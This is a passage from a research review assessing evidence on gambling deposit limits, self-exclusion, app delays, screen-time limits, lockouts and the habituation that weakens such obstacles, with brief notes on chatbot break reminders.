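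Over the next 30 days, people shown the normal page deposited about £266 on average, compared with an estimated £265 and £273 for the other two pages. These figures are very weak evidence about whether limits work. The people who set limits had been depositing about £983 a month, so even if each limit had stopped all of their deposits, the largest gap in uptake between groups, 1.5 percentage points, would have changed a group's average by only about £15, close to the trial's margin of error.

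Many of the limits were also too high to restrict spending much. The median limit was equivalent to about £33 a day, but the average was £2,677 because some customers chose very high limits. In an earlier trial by the same team, removing the highest options from the menu led customers to set limits about half as high. They also deposited less, but the difference was not statistically significant.

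The team originally wanted a tougher commitment device that would message a friend or colleague chosen by the gambler if the gambler broke a limit. bet365 said it couldn't build this. The company also ruled out testing new customers, roughly half of whom set a limit when they register, so the trial mostly reached people who had already declined to set one.

### A trial with many more limits

Ivanova, Magnusson and Carlbring (2019), in *Deposit Limit Prompt in Online Gambling for Reducing Gambling Intensity*, followed for 90 days the gambling of 4,328 new Paf customers in Finland who mainly played online slots. Paf randomly assigned them to see a prompt during registration, just before their first deposit, just after it, or not at all. The prompt asked how much they were prepared to spend, and they could decline to answer.

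| When the prompt appeared | Set a limit | Limit-setters who reached it | Limit-setters who raised or removed it | Median net loss (whole sample = 100) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Never | 6.5% | 74% | 41% | 99.8 |
| During registration | 45.0% | 47% | 31% | 100.0 |
| Before the first deposit | 38.8% | 53% | 29% | 100.0 |
| After the first deposit | 21.9% | 61% | 39% | 99.8 |

Asking people a single question at registration made them about seven times as likely to set a limit, but the typical loss was nearly the same for those who were asked and those who were not. The prompts also did not reduce losses among the 10% of players who gambled on the most days.

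This is probably partly because around a quarter of customers never gambled on the site again after their first day, so there was little for a limit to prevent. Customers who reached a limit could also have it raised or removed within a week, and about a third of those who set limits did so. Ivanova and colleagues suggest that the people who most needed a limit either declined it, chose one too high to matter, or got rid of it.

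But the trial doesn't rule out a benefit for some people. Among players who lost money, the prompted groups lost about 8% less than the others, with a margin of error from roughly 20% less to 7% more. The prompts led only about 29 extra people in every 100 to set a limit. If the true effect were a 20% reduction across the whole group, and all of it came from those 29 people, they would have cut their losses by more than half. The trial shows that offering this kind of limit doesn't do much for the average new customer, but as Ivanova and colleagues acknowledge, it can't show whether having a limit helps the people whom a prompt persuades to set one.

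The researchers had planned to measure "theoretical loss", the amount a player would expect to lose given their stakes and the odds, but switched to actual net loss because it seemed more stable in this sample. Paf also funded Ivanova's doctoral position, although it gained little from a finding that its tool made no difference.

### Why not compare people with and without limits?

An operator could simply check whether customers with limits lose less than customers without them. The Paf data show why that would be misleading.

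Among customers who saw no prompt, those who set a limit and kept it lost nearly three times as much as those who set none. This is probably because the people who sought out a limit already knew they were spending too much, not because limits caused the extra losses. At bet365, too, customers who set limits had deposited almost four times as much as other customers in the month before the trial.

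Among customers who saw the prompt during registration, by contrast, those who set a limit and kept it lost about a third less than those who set none. The prompt had led many ordinary players to set limits, including some who would never have gambled much. Players who wanted to spend more could raise or remove their limit, and those who did no longer counted as having kept it.

The same tool on the same website therefore appeared to triple losses in one group and cut them by a third in another, while the randomised comparison found no clear effect. This is a selection problem, because people who restrict their own gambling differ from people who don't, often in already wanting to stop. It is therefore hard to separate the effect of the restriction from the effect of wanting it.

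### Does it help to make limits compulsory?

Norway has the best-known national example of a compulsory limit. Norsk Tipping's customers must choose their own loss limit before they play, and since 2016 there has also been a ceiling of 20,000 kroner a month, according to Gaming Intelligence.

Players generally choose limits far below the ceiling, averaging 3,600 kroner a month by Norsk Tipping's own figures. In *The effect of loss-limit reminders on gambling behavior*, 7,884 of 54,002 players, or about 15%, passed 80% of their monthly limit at least once between January and March 2017. So at least some people choose a limit low enough that it could restrict them, even when setting one is mandatory.

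A spending limit affects only people who would otherwise exceed it. Broda, LaPlante and colleagues (2008) studied deposit caps at the betting company bwin in *Virtual harm reduction efforts for Internet gambling*. The caps were then €1,000 a day and €5,000 a month. Over two years, only 160 of 47,000 customers tried to exceed them, and those customers' betting was slightly worse afterwards. A cap that affects 0.3% of customers might still prevent some ruinous losses, but it doesn't help someone who can't afford to lose €500.

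Norway has been lowering loss limits for the people it considers most at risk. In 2023, Norsk Tipping cut the limit for its youngest adult customers to 2,000 kroner a month. From 1 February 2025, it also lowered the limit to 3,000 kroner for customers aged 20 and 21 and to 5,000 for those aged 22 to 24, according to Lottery Daily's *Norsk Tipping lowers loss limits for young players* (2025). The operator's research had found that one in five men aged 18 to 25 were at risk of gambling problems.

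In September 2025, the government also capped bingo-hall losses at 900 kroner a day and 4,400 a month. Members of the Norwegian parliament objected in a motion that this would badly hurt the voluntary organisations that bingo halls fund, while Norsk Tipping's customers could still lose 4,000 kroner a day and 7,500 a month on bingo. Norsk Tipping had earlier cut its monthly limit for riskier online games to 5,000 kroner, so it appears to have raised that limit since.

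Vixio's *Norwegian Problem Gamblers Halved, Report Says* covers a University of Bergen survey that put the number of problem gamblers at about 23,000, down from about 55,000 in 2019. Norsk Tipping lowered its loss limits between the two surveys, but the authorities also made it harder for foreign gambling sites to advertise and take payments, and the regulator credited those restrictions for the drop. The pandemic also occurred in this period. Two national surveys can't separate the effects of the loss limits, the restrictions and the pandemic.

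More recent figures have similar problems. According to Lotteritilsynet's *Ansvarlegheit og kanalisering hos Norsk Tipping og Norsk Rikstoto* (2026), the two state-approved operators report that their players' average losses are falling. But the regulator is worried about how many new customers are taking up Norsk Tipping's casino games, and new customers who lose less than existing ones can lower the average without anyone cutting back. If 100 people lose 1,000 kroner each and 50 newcomers lose 200 each, the average falls from 1,000 kroner to 733.

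Norsk Tipping estimated that cutting the online limit from 10,000 to 5,000 kroner would reduce customers' losses by 250 to 300 million kroner a year, and that the reduction could be larger if players moved to unregulated companies. Those players would still be losing money to other companies, so this is an estimate of Norsk Tipping's lost income.

Carry-over rules can also weaken a compulsory limit. At Norsk Rikstoto, which runs betting on horse races, players can carry forward unused loss allowance from the previous three months. If the whole amount carries over, someone with a monthly limit of 2,000 kroner who hasn't gambled for three months could lose 8,000 in the next month. The regulator, Lotteritilsynet, criticised the company in its *Endelig tilsynsrapport ansvarlig spill Norsk Rikstoto* (2026) for identifying this risk without proposing new measures.

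### What self-exclusion asks of a gambler

Self-exclusion is stricter than a spending limit because it permits no spending at all. In Britain, gamblers can register with Gamstop, a free service that blocks them from every licensed online operator for between six months and five years. They can't cancel before the minimum period ends. Some banks also let customers block gambling payments. To remove the block, Monzo customers must speak to customer support and then wait 48 hours.

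Few people use these tools. One operator told the Behavioural Insights Team that 0.1% of its customers had self-excluded, and another said 6%. Research on seven major British operators found that 2.3% of customers had. People often self-excluded after losing money.

People who do exclude themselves tend to get better. *Self-exclusion program* began with 161 people who had excluded themselves and followed them for up to two years. Nearly three-quarters of the initial group met the criteria for pathological gambling. Participants' urges weakened, they felt more in control, and gambling caused them fewer problems at work, in their social lives and in their moods. Unlike the trials of limits, this study measured harm directly. Another study, described in *Gambling Harm-Minimisation Tools and Their Impact on Gambling Behaviour*, found that participants had fewer symptoms after six months, though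 the fifth who had tried to breach their exclusion improved less.

A gambler who signs up for self-exclusion after a terrible month is likely to have a better one next even without the block, just as players bet less after an unusually intense hour. They have also just decided to stop, and may have told their family or sought treatment. Studies that follow only people who excluded themselves therefore can't show how much of the improvement came from the block.

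*Self-Exclusion among Online Poker Gamblers* improves on this by comparing 4,887 people who excluded themselves from a poker site for the first time with 4,451 other customers of the same gender and age who had held accounts for as long. After the exclusion ended, self-excluders spent less money and time on the site over 12 months. But self-exclusion had no significant effect on spending among the customers who had spent the most, and exclusions shorter than three months had no significant effect on the heaviest users. The study also didn't match people by how much they wanted to stop, and its records miss any poker played on other sites.

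The earlier reviews summarized in *Prevention and Harm Reduction Interventions for Adult Gambling at the Local Level* agree that self-excluders generally feel better off, but disagree about whether they gamble less. Some found that people kept to the ban and then returned to their old habits.

### The French seven-day trial

Assigning self-exclusion at random avoids the selection problem, though it is then no longer really the gambler's own decision. In *Effectiveness of At-Risk Gamblers' Temporary Self-Exclusion from Internet Gambling Sites*, Caillon, Grall-Bronnec and colleagues (2018) recruited 60 French gamblers with a moderate level of problems. Half carried on as usual, while the other half, with an interviewer's help, excluded themselves from their favourite gambling sites for seven days, the minimum under French law. They could extend the ban afterwards, but nobody did.

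After 15 days and again after two months, the groups did not differ significantly in the money they wagered or the time they spent gambling. The results therefore don't support the "medium-term impact" on gambling habits mentioned in the paper's abstract, on either measure. But after two months, those who had taken the week off felt less desire to gamble, were less likely to believe they could control the outcome of a game, and felt more able to stop.

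The evidence for these differences is weak. All three only just reached the usual threshold for statistical significance, and the researchers compared the groups on 11 measures at that point without adjusting for the number of tests. With that many comparisons, one or two can easily look significant by chance.

The main result is also weaker than it looks. The researchers measured gambling over each person's last seven active days (days on which they gambled at least once). If someone went from gambling four days a week to two but bet the same amount each time, this measure would show no change. It would also often have included days from before the exclusion, because participants gambled only about three times a week on average and were interviewed 15 days after the exclusion began, about eight days after it ended.

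Most participants didn't think they had a gambling problem, so the trial tested a week off that people hadn't asked for. It offers little evidence about desperate gamblers who exclude themselves for five years. Still, only one person said they regretted taking part, and none reported gambling on other websites during the week. Many said the pause let them reflect or do other things.

### Separating the restriction from the wish to stop

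Researchers could get clearer answers by randomly offering some people a tougher commitment device, then comparing everyone who got the offer, including those who refused, with everyone who didn't. The Behavioural Insights Team describes a trial that did this with smokers. Those who got the offer could put money into a savings account for six months, and would lose it to charity if they then failed a nicotine test. They were more likely to pass the test than smokers who didn't get the offer. Since the offer was random, a stronger wish to quit can't explain the difference. Commitment devices can therefore work for some habits, at least when breaking the commitment costs money.

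For gambling limits, Ivanova and colleagues propose randomly assigning people a mandatory limit of a certain size. For self-exclusion, an operator could randomly vary the length of the ban, say between three months and six, among people who have already asked for one, so that everyone in the comparison would already want to stop.

Norway's new rules may also have created a natural experiment. A Norsk Tipping customer's maximum loss rises from 5,000 to 20,000 kroner a month when they turn 25, and people just under and just over that age are presumably much alike. If losses rise sharply at 25, the lower cap was holding them down. The average player has a self-chosen limit of 3,600 kroner and wouldn't notice the change, so any effect should appear among the heaviest gamblers.

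## Do delays, timers and lockouts reduce phone and social media use?

Short delays and self-set limits reduce phone and social media use, by roughly a sixth to a third in the better trials. Those trials lasted one to three months, and the participants had all agreed to try the tools. Timers that a platform switches on and users can dismiss with a tap seem to have a much smaller effect. Lockouts probably cut use the most, as long as people put up with them, but there is less research on them.

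Researchers can track phone and social media use more fully than gambling, because software on someone's phone can log their use of several competing apps at once, while a gambling operator's records cover only the bets placed with that operator. The phone software still misses use on a laptop.

### Six seconds before the app opens

one sec is a phone app that puts a short delay in front of other apps. The user picks the ones they open too often, such as Instagram. The next time they tap on Instagram, one sec shows an animation for a few seconds (six by default), then asks whether they want to continue or turn back.

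Grüning, Riedel and Lorenz-Spreen (2023), in *Directing smartphone use through the self-nudge app one sec*, followed 280 users for six weeks. People gave up on 36% of their attempts to open a chosen app, and by the end they were making 37% fewer attempts than in the first week. The paper reports that these two effects together reduced openings by 57%.

The 57% reduction is in how often people opened apps, though one sec's website describes it as a reduction in "app usage". Someone who opens Instagram half as often could still spend as much time on it. The study also compared users with their own first week, not with similar people who didn't have the app. People presumably install one sec when their phone use is bothering them, and some would have cut down anyway, like the gamblers who excluded themselves after a terrible month. The researchers also have a stake in the result, since Riedel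 built the app and the company's website lists Grüning as its lead scientist.

A second experiment, with 500 people online, tested how each of the app's three features affected viewing of social media video clips. The option to turn back reduced viewing the most. The wait also reduced it, but a message encouraging people to think about what they were doing did not.

Six seconds is very little time for an urge to fade, so the app one sec probably works mainly by breaking a habit. If so, the delay should help less when a person knows what they want and has been looking forward to it all day.

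*A Longitudinal In-the-Wild Investigation of Design Frictions to Prevent Smartphone Overuse* (Haliburton, Grüning and colleagues, 2024) covers a longer period, using logs from 1,039 existing users of one sec who had had the app for an average of 13.4 weeks. Attempts to open the chosen apps dropped steeply at first and then levelled off. Users turned back on a third of attempts overall, but less often as the months went by. They may have stopped opening apps absent-mindedly, leaving mostly deliberate attempts, or they may have got used to the wait. Some users described each of these. The logs leave out anyone who had stopped using one sec before the researchers invited users to take part.

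### A trial that counted minutes

The Danish Competition and Consumer Authority worked with Grüning and Riedel to run a stronger test of the same idea, using an adapted version of one sec. *Disrupting Social Media Habits* (2025) logged the social media use of 269 teenagers aged 13 to 17 for two weeks, then randomly assigned each teenager one of three obstacles for four weeks. At the start, they averaged 3 hours and 19 minutes a day on social media.

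| Group | What happened when they opened a social media app | Prompts at which they turned back | Change in number of sessions | Change in daily time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Waiting | A six-second wait, then a choice to continue or turn back | 27.6% | −59% | −36% |
| Planning | They chose how many minutes to spend, and got a reminder when the time was up | 22.6% | −38% | −31% |
| Reflection | At every fifth opening, they answered questions about why they were there and how they felt | 13.8% | About −8% on weekdays | Little change |

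For someone who spends three hours a day on social media, a 36% reduction is 65 minutes. The effect appeared immediately and held for all four weeks. A preprint on the same trial, *Disrupting Digital Habits Among Danish Adolescence*, gives slightly larger reductions of 38.0% for waiting and 33.8% for planning.

The teenagers in the waiting group had 59% fewer sessions, but their sessions became 40% longer, so their total time fell by much less than the number of sessions. Multiplying the two figures gives a 43% fall in time, but this is approximate because the authority estimated each with a separate model. A six-second wait before the app opens makes a 20-second check much less attractive but hardly changes the appeal of an hour-long session. The median participant opened Snapchat 25 times a day, which would mean two and a half minutes of waiting in total, while someone who opens a role-play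 chatbot once and stays for five hours would wait six seconds.

The planning group did nearly as well without a compulsory wait at the start. They chose how long to spend by moving a slider, and had to do a small task, such as tracing a pattern with a finger, to continue past that time. This supports the idea that making people decide matters more than making them wait. The reflection group's poor result is harder to interpret, because those teenagers saw their questions only a fifth of the time. More frequent questions might have worked better, or might have become unbearable.

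Every group had an obstacle, so the percentages compare teenagers' use with their own use in the first two weeks. The reflection group serves as a rough substitute for a control group. Its use barely changed, so the time of year and knowing they were being watched are unlikely to explain the fall in the other two groups.

Heavy users cut down more than average, by 42% in the waiting group. This is encouraging because a small fixed obstacle might be expected to stop only mild urges. Regression to the mean could explain part of the difference, but probably not all of it, since reductions were smaller throughout the reflection group. In the planning group, teenagers with high scores for social media addiction cut their time by 38%, compared with 23% for those with low scores. There was no such pattern in the waiting group, and the authority's report is inconsistent on whether teenagers with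 more self-control benefited more or less from the wait.

The trial's software ran only on phones, and the authority couldn't check whether participants had connected all of their social media apps to it. A teenager who switched from TikTok on a phone to TikTok on a laptop would appear to have reduced their use. The participants were volunteers who received an incentive, and the authority acknowledges that they may have been more receptive than other teenagers. Still, the trial is the best evidence that a trivial delay can meaningfully reduce total use, at least for a month.

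### Limits people set for themselves

A delay prompts people to decide again each time they open an app, while a daily limit is a commitment device that they set once, in advance. Randomised trials of gambling limits found no clear effect on how much people gambled, but the largest trial of phone limits found a clear effect on phone use.

For *Digital Addiction* (2021), Allcott, Gentzkow and Song recruited about 2,000 American adults with Android phones through Facebook and Instagram ads. All participants installed an app that measured their screen time. The experiment focused on Facebook, Instagram, Twitter, Snapchat, YouTube and web browsers, which participants used for an average of 153 minutes a day.

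Half of the experiment tested limits by letting a random group set a daily allowance for each app on their phones. Any change to an allowance took effect the next day. When the allowance ran out, the app closed. Some people could then "snooze" the limit to get more time immediately, others had to wait 2, 5 or 20 minutes, and the rest couldn't snooze.

People offered these limits used the six apps for 22 fewer minutes a day than people who were not, a 16% reduction. The effect shrank only slightly over 12 weeks. Nobody paid them to set a limit, but 78% set one low enough to restrict their use and kept using the limits into the last weeks of the experiment.

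That is a much better result than Paf got from asking new gambling customers to set a limit, probably for several reasons. Allcott and colleagues first asked people how much time they would ideally spend on each app, then encouraged them to set limits to match. They suspect that simply making the feature available would have done less. Their participants had also volunteered for a study of their screen time. Finally, a reduction in phone use is easier to detect because nearly everyone uses a phone every day, whereas many of Paf's new customers soon stopped gambling on the site.

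Participants seem to have wanted the limits, since on average they were willing to give up $4.20 to keep them for three weeks. But people without limits underestimated their future use by about 6 minutes a day, even though the researchers kept reminding them of their past use. Someone who makes this mistake may choose a limit that is slightly too loose.

### What happened when the payments stopped

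In the other half of the experiment, a random group could earn $50 for each hour they cut from their average daily use of the six apps over three weeks, up to $150. That works out at $2.50 for each hour not spent on the apps. Their use fell by 56 minutes a day, or 39%.

This part of the experiment used payments rather than friction, but it tests whether a temporary reduction in use outlasts its cause, as supporters of friction hope. In the three weeks after the payments stopped, the paid group still used the apps for 19 minutes a day less than the others, about a third of the original effect. In the next three weeks the difference was 12 minutes, about a fifth. More of the effect lasted than in the Norwegian trial of gambling breaks, perhaps because cutting use by 39% for three weeks changes a person's routine much more than an occasional 15-minute wait.

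Allcott and colleagues interpret the lasting reduction as evidence of habit formation, meaning that using an app today makes a person want it more tomorrow. They define digital addiction as habit formation combined with self-control problems, where people use apps more than they would have chosen in advance. This economist's definition is much broader than a clinical one and can include people who are mildly addicted but otherwise fine.

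Allcott and colleagues estimated from these results that self-control problems cause 31% of the use they studied. The limits directly reduced use by 22 minutes a day, but lower use also weakens the habit, which lowers use a little further, and so on. They used an economic model to estimate that, if this process continued indefinitely, use would fall by 48 minutes a day, which is 31% of the original 153.

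More than half of that 48-minute reduction was estimated by the model rather than observed, and the model relies on assumptions about how quickly habits fade and how demand responds to a change in cost. The researchers also assumed that the limits eliminated self-control problems completely. This assumption is cautious, because if people still gave in sometimes, by snoozing a limit or setting it too high, the true share would be larger. The sample was not representative of American adults, and the experiment took place in the early months of the coronavirus pandemic, when 88% of participants said they were using their phones more.

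*Digital addiction* (Allcott, Gentzkow and Song, 2026), a policy brief published in June by The Hamilton Project, again presents evidence from a field experiment. The Hamilton Project summarises the finding as digital addiction driving about one-third of social media use. The experiment dates from 2020, and its six apps included web browsers but not TikTok.

### Timers that users can dismiss

Most people who encounter a time limit on social media didn't ask for it. In 2023, TikTok introduced a 60-minute daily limit for teenagers, which worked as a reminder they could bypass. The Danish Competition and Consumer Authority says the limit seems to have barely changed behaviour, citing an October 2024 NPR report on internal TikTok documents that emerged in a lawsuit over teenagers' safety.

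Being easy to dismiss may not be the whole problem, since one sec is too. The difference might be that its users chose it, or that it interrupts them before they start. In a trial of an app called Wellspent, users set their own time limits for the apps they found most problematic. When they reached a limit, a full-screen message encouraged them to stop, but they could ignore it. *Effects of an intervention targeting social media app use on well‐being outcomes* found that people with the app spent less time on their most problematic apps than a control group did, and reported less problematic smartphone use overall. Their scores for problematic social media use, which the app was made to reduce, did not improve significantly. So a message that people can ignore may reduce use when they have asked for it, even if it doesn't clearly reduce problematic use of social media.

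Even then, the effect may not last. *Active nudging towards digital well-being* describes an experiment with features already built into iPhones, which the researchers made easy to opt out of. Participants' old patterns of use began to return after a few days.

TikTok's weak timers have become a legal issue in the European Union. The Digital Services Act requires very large platforms to assess the risks of their design and take effective steps to reduce them. On 6 February 2026, the European Commission announced in *Commission preliminarily finds TikTok's addictive design in breach* (2026) that it had preliminarily found TikTok had done neither properly. The Commission objected to infinite scroll, autoplay, push notifications and highly personalised recommendations. It also concluded that TikTok's time-management tools don't seem to help users control their use, because they are "easy to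 dismiss and introduce limited friction", and that parental controls require too much time and skill from parents.

A TikTok spokesperson told Tech Policy Press that the findings were a "categorically false and entirely meritless depiction of our platform" and that the company would challenge them by every means available (Stokel-Walker, 2026, *The EU Wants to Label 'Addictive Design' a Systemic Risk*). The fine could be up to 6% of the global turnover of TikTok's parent company, ByteDance. ByteDance reportedly hoped for a turnover of as much as $186 billion in 2025, which would make the maximum fine about $11 billion.

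In July, the European Commission added preliminary findings on the protection of minors to its case against TikTok, according to Isola (2026), in *Can the EU Make TikTok Take Responsibility for Its Rabbit Holes?*. On 6 November it added another, on TikTok's main feed. According to the Commission's *Commission preliminarily finds TikTok's 'For You' feed in breach*, the more someone watches videos about sadness or body image, the more of them the feed recommends. The Commission had apparently not made a final decision by mid-November.

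The Commission wants TikTok to disable infinite scroll over time, change its recommendations and introduce effective "screen time breaks", including at night. The evidence for these remedies is uneven. The Danish results give some reason to think that disabling infinite scroll would reduce use by restoring moments of decision. The closest large trial of enforced breaks is the Norwegian one, in which many gamblers were soon betting again. A break that begins at midnight might work better, because a tired teenager could go to sleep instead.

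### Locking people out

Users can't simply dismiss the strictest tools. Some require effort, such as LocknType, which made people type a string of digits before a distracting app would open. Others block access outright. GoalKeeper, a research app, had people set a time goal and locked them out of their phones for longer and longer periods if they went over it.

Lukoff, Rao and colleagues (2023) report in *SwitchTube* that earlier research generally found that stricter tools reduce screen time more. But strict tools also frustrate people, who then abandon them. Haliburton and colleagues summarise the GoalKeeper study as finding that light restrictions best balanced effectiveness and user experience. A designer who looked only at minutes saved during a short trial would choose the strictest version, which people might later abandon.

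There is little evidence about where that balance lies. *Digital Behavior Change Interventions for Digital Overuse* reviews 32 studies, of which five used friction and four used blocking or removal. Allcott and colleagues randomly varied how strict limits were in their experiment. Some people could snooze a limit immediately, others had to wait up to 20 minutes, and others couldn't snooze it at all. They left the comparison of these groups for a separate paper. Only about 4% of people with limits permanently opted out of them, so moderately strict limits don't have to drive people away, at least among study participants who set their own limits.

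Lockouts also block things that people want. A student who has locked YouTube to avoid comedy clips can't watch a programming tutorial either. Lukoff and colleagues surveyed 606 American YouTube users about what they wanted to change, and 37% of the goals they named were about spending less time there. About half were about watching more of some kinds of video and less of others, which a timer doesn't help with.

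SwitchTube was a version of YouTube with two modes. Focus Mode opened on a search box, with recommendations hidden by default and no autoplay. Explore Mode opened on an endless list of recommended videos. Forty-six people who wanted to change their YouTube habits used three versions of the app for a week each: Focus only, Explore only, and one with a switch between the two. With the switch, people felt more in control, were more satisfied and found that their viewing fitted their goals better.

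The obvious risk is that people who can turn temptation back on with one tap will do so. SwitchTube participants mostly described useful reasons for switching, such as starting with a specific search and exploring from there. But Lukoff and colleagues based their main comparisons on how people rated the experience, so the study offers better evidence that people like an adjustable restriction than that it makes them watch less. They had also deliberately made Explore Mode more distracting than ordinary YouTube by adding the word "viral" to every search, so it was easy to improve on.

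The problem it addresses is even worse for chatbots. A person can get help with a job application and spend five hours on a fantasy story in the same window, and a time-based lockout would block both.

### Did using less make people feel better?

The teenagers in the Danish trial spent about an hour less a day on social media but reported no change in well-being, satisfaction with social media, social connection or fear of missing out. They didn't feel more in control of their use either, which is odd if lack of control was the problem. The only improvement was a modest fall in how much the waiting group felt they overused social media. The trial had six measures in each of three groups, and about one of those 18 comparisons would look significant by chance.

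Teenagers in the waiting and planning groups may have slept more. The gap between their last use of social media at night and their first use the next day grew by about 15 minutes. This gap is only the time available for sleep, and they could have used the extra minutes to watch television.

Results from the American adults were somewhat better. Both the limits and the payments lowered scores on a smartphone addiction questionnaire, and people were less likely to report losing sleep because of their phone or using it longer than they intended. Their actual use also came closer to the amount they considered ideal. This is a better measure of compulsive use than a count of minutes. However, participants knew which tools they had been given, and someone who has spent weeks trying to use their phone less may be inclined to report that it worked.

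Allcott and colleagues report that general well-being improved only in the group that was paid, which had cut its use more. Most of that improvement came from better concentration and less distraction. Changes in happiness, life satisfaction, anxiety and depression were not statistically significant.

It is also unclear how much any improvement depends on the particular tool. In *A Mobile Intervention for Self-Efficacious and Goal-Directed Smartphone Use*, an app that helped people plan their phone use reduced problematic use and daily time on the phone, but no more than a conventional digital detox did. People who sign up to change a habit may improve by a similar amount whichever kind of structured help they get.

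One explanation for these flat results is that a month or two is too short for an extra hour a day to change someone's life. Another is that much of the lost time had little value to people. Allcott and colleagues point out that people gave up 39% of their use for $2.50 an hour, so they can't have valued those hours much. If the Danish teenagers felt the same way about the hour they lost, that would help explain why they neither missed it nor felt much better without it.

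## How do habituation and workarounds erode the effect?

Obstacles lose their effect mainly because people get used to them (habituation) or get the same thing somewhere else (a workaround). In field studies of a tool that limits time online, a fixed prompt became less effective within days, and most people who kept using the tool eventually turned the prompts off. In one Swedish survey, about half of the gamblers who had barred themselves from every licensed operator had gambled anyway.

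Habituation and workarounds need different remedies. A redesigned message may catch the attention of someone who had stopped noticing the old one, but it has no effect on someone who has opened a rival app.

### A prompt that weakens within a week

HabitLab is a browser extension that Stanford researchers built to help people spend less time on websites they choose. It has 27 kinds of obstacle, including a running clock, a ten-second wait before Facebook opens, a hidden news feed, and a tab that closes after a minute unless the user asks for more time. People find the tool on their own, often through press coverage, and about four in five users are men.

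Kovacs, Wu and Bernstein (2018), in *Rotating Online Behavior Change Interventions Increases Effectiveness But Also Increases Attrition*, followed 217 new users. Each user saw the same obstacle on every visit to a site for one to seven days at a time, and a randomly chosen obstacle on each visit for an equal number of days. The order of the two conditions was random.

With a fixed obstacle, daily time on a site started at about 117 seconds and rose by 25% for each day the person had already seen the obstacle. At that rate it would triple in five days, so the rise can't continue for long. The estimate also rests on only 124 daily records. The rise could also reflect people losing resolve in the days after they install the tool, regardless of which obstacle they see.

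Rotating the obstacles seemed to help. People spent about 96 seconds a day on a site when the obstacles changed, 34% less than the 146 seconds they spent when the obstacles stayed the same. Fading enthusiasm alone wouldn't explain the difference, because it should affect both conditions.

But rotation also drove people away. After a week, 68% of those who started with a fixed obstacle still had HabitLab installed, compared with 39% of those who started with rotation. These dropouts also make the 34% figure less certain. If the people who left were mostly those whom the obstacles weren't helping, rotation would look more effective than it was. Kovacs and colleagues acknowledge they can't rule this out.

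Rotating obstacles saves each remaining user more time than keeping one fixed, but more people uninstall the rotating version, so it may save less time overall. Suppose 100 people install each version, and anyone who uninstalls it goes back to their old habits. After a week, 68 people still use the fixed version and 39 use the rotating one. If the fixed obstacle saves each remaining user s seconds a day, rotation saves s + 50. The daily totals are then 68s and 39(s + 50) seconds, which are equal when s is about 67. Rotation therefore saves more time overall only if the fixed obstacle was saving each remaining user less than about 67 seconds a day. The experiment had no group without obstacles, so it can't show whether that was true.

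A short explanation seems to prevent many of the dropouts. In another experiment with 93 new users, some saw a message naming each new obstacle and explaining that HabitLab rotates them. After a week, 79% of those users still had the tool, compared with 44% of those who got no explanation. Retention was about the same (80%) when the message also included a button to turn off the new obstacle. The explanation didn't appear to make the obstacles less effective, though the groups were small. Many people may have left because they thought the tool was behaving erratically.

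Of 782 people who filled in a form when they uninstalled HabitLab, about a third said the obstacles were annoying and a third said the tool didn't feel effective. One wrote that it "became like ads". The researchers also note that the Facebook obstacles with the lowest dropout, which only display the time spent, are among the least effective.

### Ceasing to notice or choosing to dismiss

A company's logs show the same click whether someone didn't take in a prompt or read it and decided to carry on.

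Research on computer security warnings offers the best evidence that people stop noticing repeated warnings. *Repetition of Computer Security Warnings Results in Differential Repetition Suppression Effects* (Kirwan, Bjornn and colleagues, 2020) describes how the brain's response to an image weakens as the image is repeated. *Tuning out security warnings* (Vance, Jenkins and colleagues, 2018) used brain scans and eye tracking to follow this over a five-day working week. Attention to the warnings declined, but recovered at least partly between workdays.

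Vance and colleagues also ran a three-week field experiment in which people heeded permission warnings less and less. When the warnings kept changing in appearance, compliance fell much more slowly and was still high at the end. This suggests that many people ignored the standard warning because it had become familiar, not because they disagreed with it.

A drop in attention isn't always a problem. *Harnessing the Challenges and Solutions to Improve Security Warnings*, a review, cites a study in which the time people spent on a message fell from about 15 seconds to 2 after three exposures. People don't need 15 seconds to reread a message they already know, so whether they still act on it is a better test.

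*Revisiting the Design Agenda for Privacy Notices and Security Warnings* (2023) cautions that people who get used to ignoring warnings in one context may also ignore them in similar contexts. If that applies to chatbots, a break reminder that appears every evening could lead users to dismiss other messages too, including more important ones.

However, a person who notices a security warning usually has a reason to follow it, because hardly anyone wants a stranger to steal their password. Someone five hours into a fantasy story with a chatbot may read every word of a break reminder and still want to continue. Research cited by Lukoff and colleagues found that people fail to resist the temptation to use media 76% of the time, compared with about 30% for smoking or drinking alcohol.

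### "Not now, ask me next time"

A second HabitLab study, *Not Now, Ask Later* (Kovacs, Wu and Bernstein, 2021), shows people weakening their own restrictions. When they installed the tool, users chose no obstacles, easy ones, medium ones or hard ones. HabitLab asked them again on later visits to the sites they wanted to use less.

Harder obstacles shortened Facebook visits more. The median session lasted 199 seconds with no obstacle, 185 with an easy one, 161 with a medium one and 135 with a hard one.

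When 8,372 users installed HabitLab, "no obstacles" was the least popular of the four options. But of the 1,240 people who made at least 200 choices, 73% were choosing no obstacle by the 200th. This group leaves out people who uninstalled HabitLab before making 200 choices, as well as anyone it helped so much that they rarely visited the sites again and so never reached 200.

In another experiment, HabitLab also let 644 users choose whether it would next ask them about difficulty on the next visit or in an hour, a day or a week. The most common combination of answers was no obstacle now and another prompt on the next visit. This suggests that these users had not given up, since someone who had would presumably pick a week. Yet people who had started choosing no obstacle seldom went back to a harder setting.

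Kovacs and colleagues compare these users to dieters who promise themselves that each lapse will be the last. By asking for another prompt, people can enjoy the site now without feeling they have abandoned their goal. Alternatively, some may have found the question useful as a reminder, although visits were no shorter when it appeared. Others may have had less reason to cut down, for instance because a deadline had passed.

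The dieter explanation fits the earlier example of present bias. HabitLab showed its question just as people arrived at a tempting site, so their answers mostly reflected what they wanted at that moment rather than what they would have chosen earlier in the day.

It is still hard to separate these deliberate choices from habit. Users took a median of 1.55 seconds to answer the difficulty question, and someone who picks "no obstacle" that quickly for the 150th time may be doing it automatically. Changing the prompt's appearance and button positions would help to distinguish the two. People who then chose differently had probably stopped noticing the question, while those who read the new version and still declined had made a decision that a better-designed prompt wouldn't change.

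People can also deliberately evade more demanding obstacles. For example, a student who must show their own attempt before a chatbot will help can type a line of filler.

### Do gambling pop-ups keep working?

Many gambling machines and websites interrupt play with messages about time, money or the odds. *The Effects of Responsible Gambling Pop-Up Messages on Gambling Behaviors and Cognitions* (Bjørseth, Simensen and colleagues, 2021) combined 18 studies of these messages. On average, they improved measures of gambling behaviour, such as the number of bets or the amount staked, by about half a standard deviation, a moderate effect by convention.

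Most of this evidence concerns the first few times people see a message. Only two of the 18 studies followed up with participants, and Bjørseth and colleagues leave habituation to future research. Of the 21 results on behaviour, 17 came from laboratories, where people usually aren't risking their own money.

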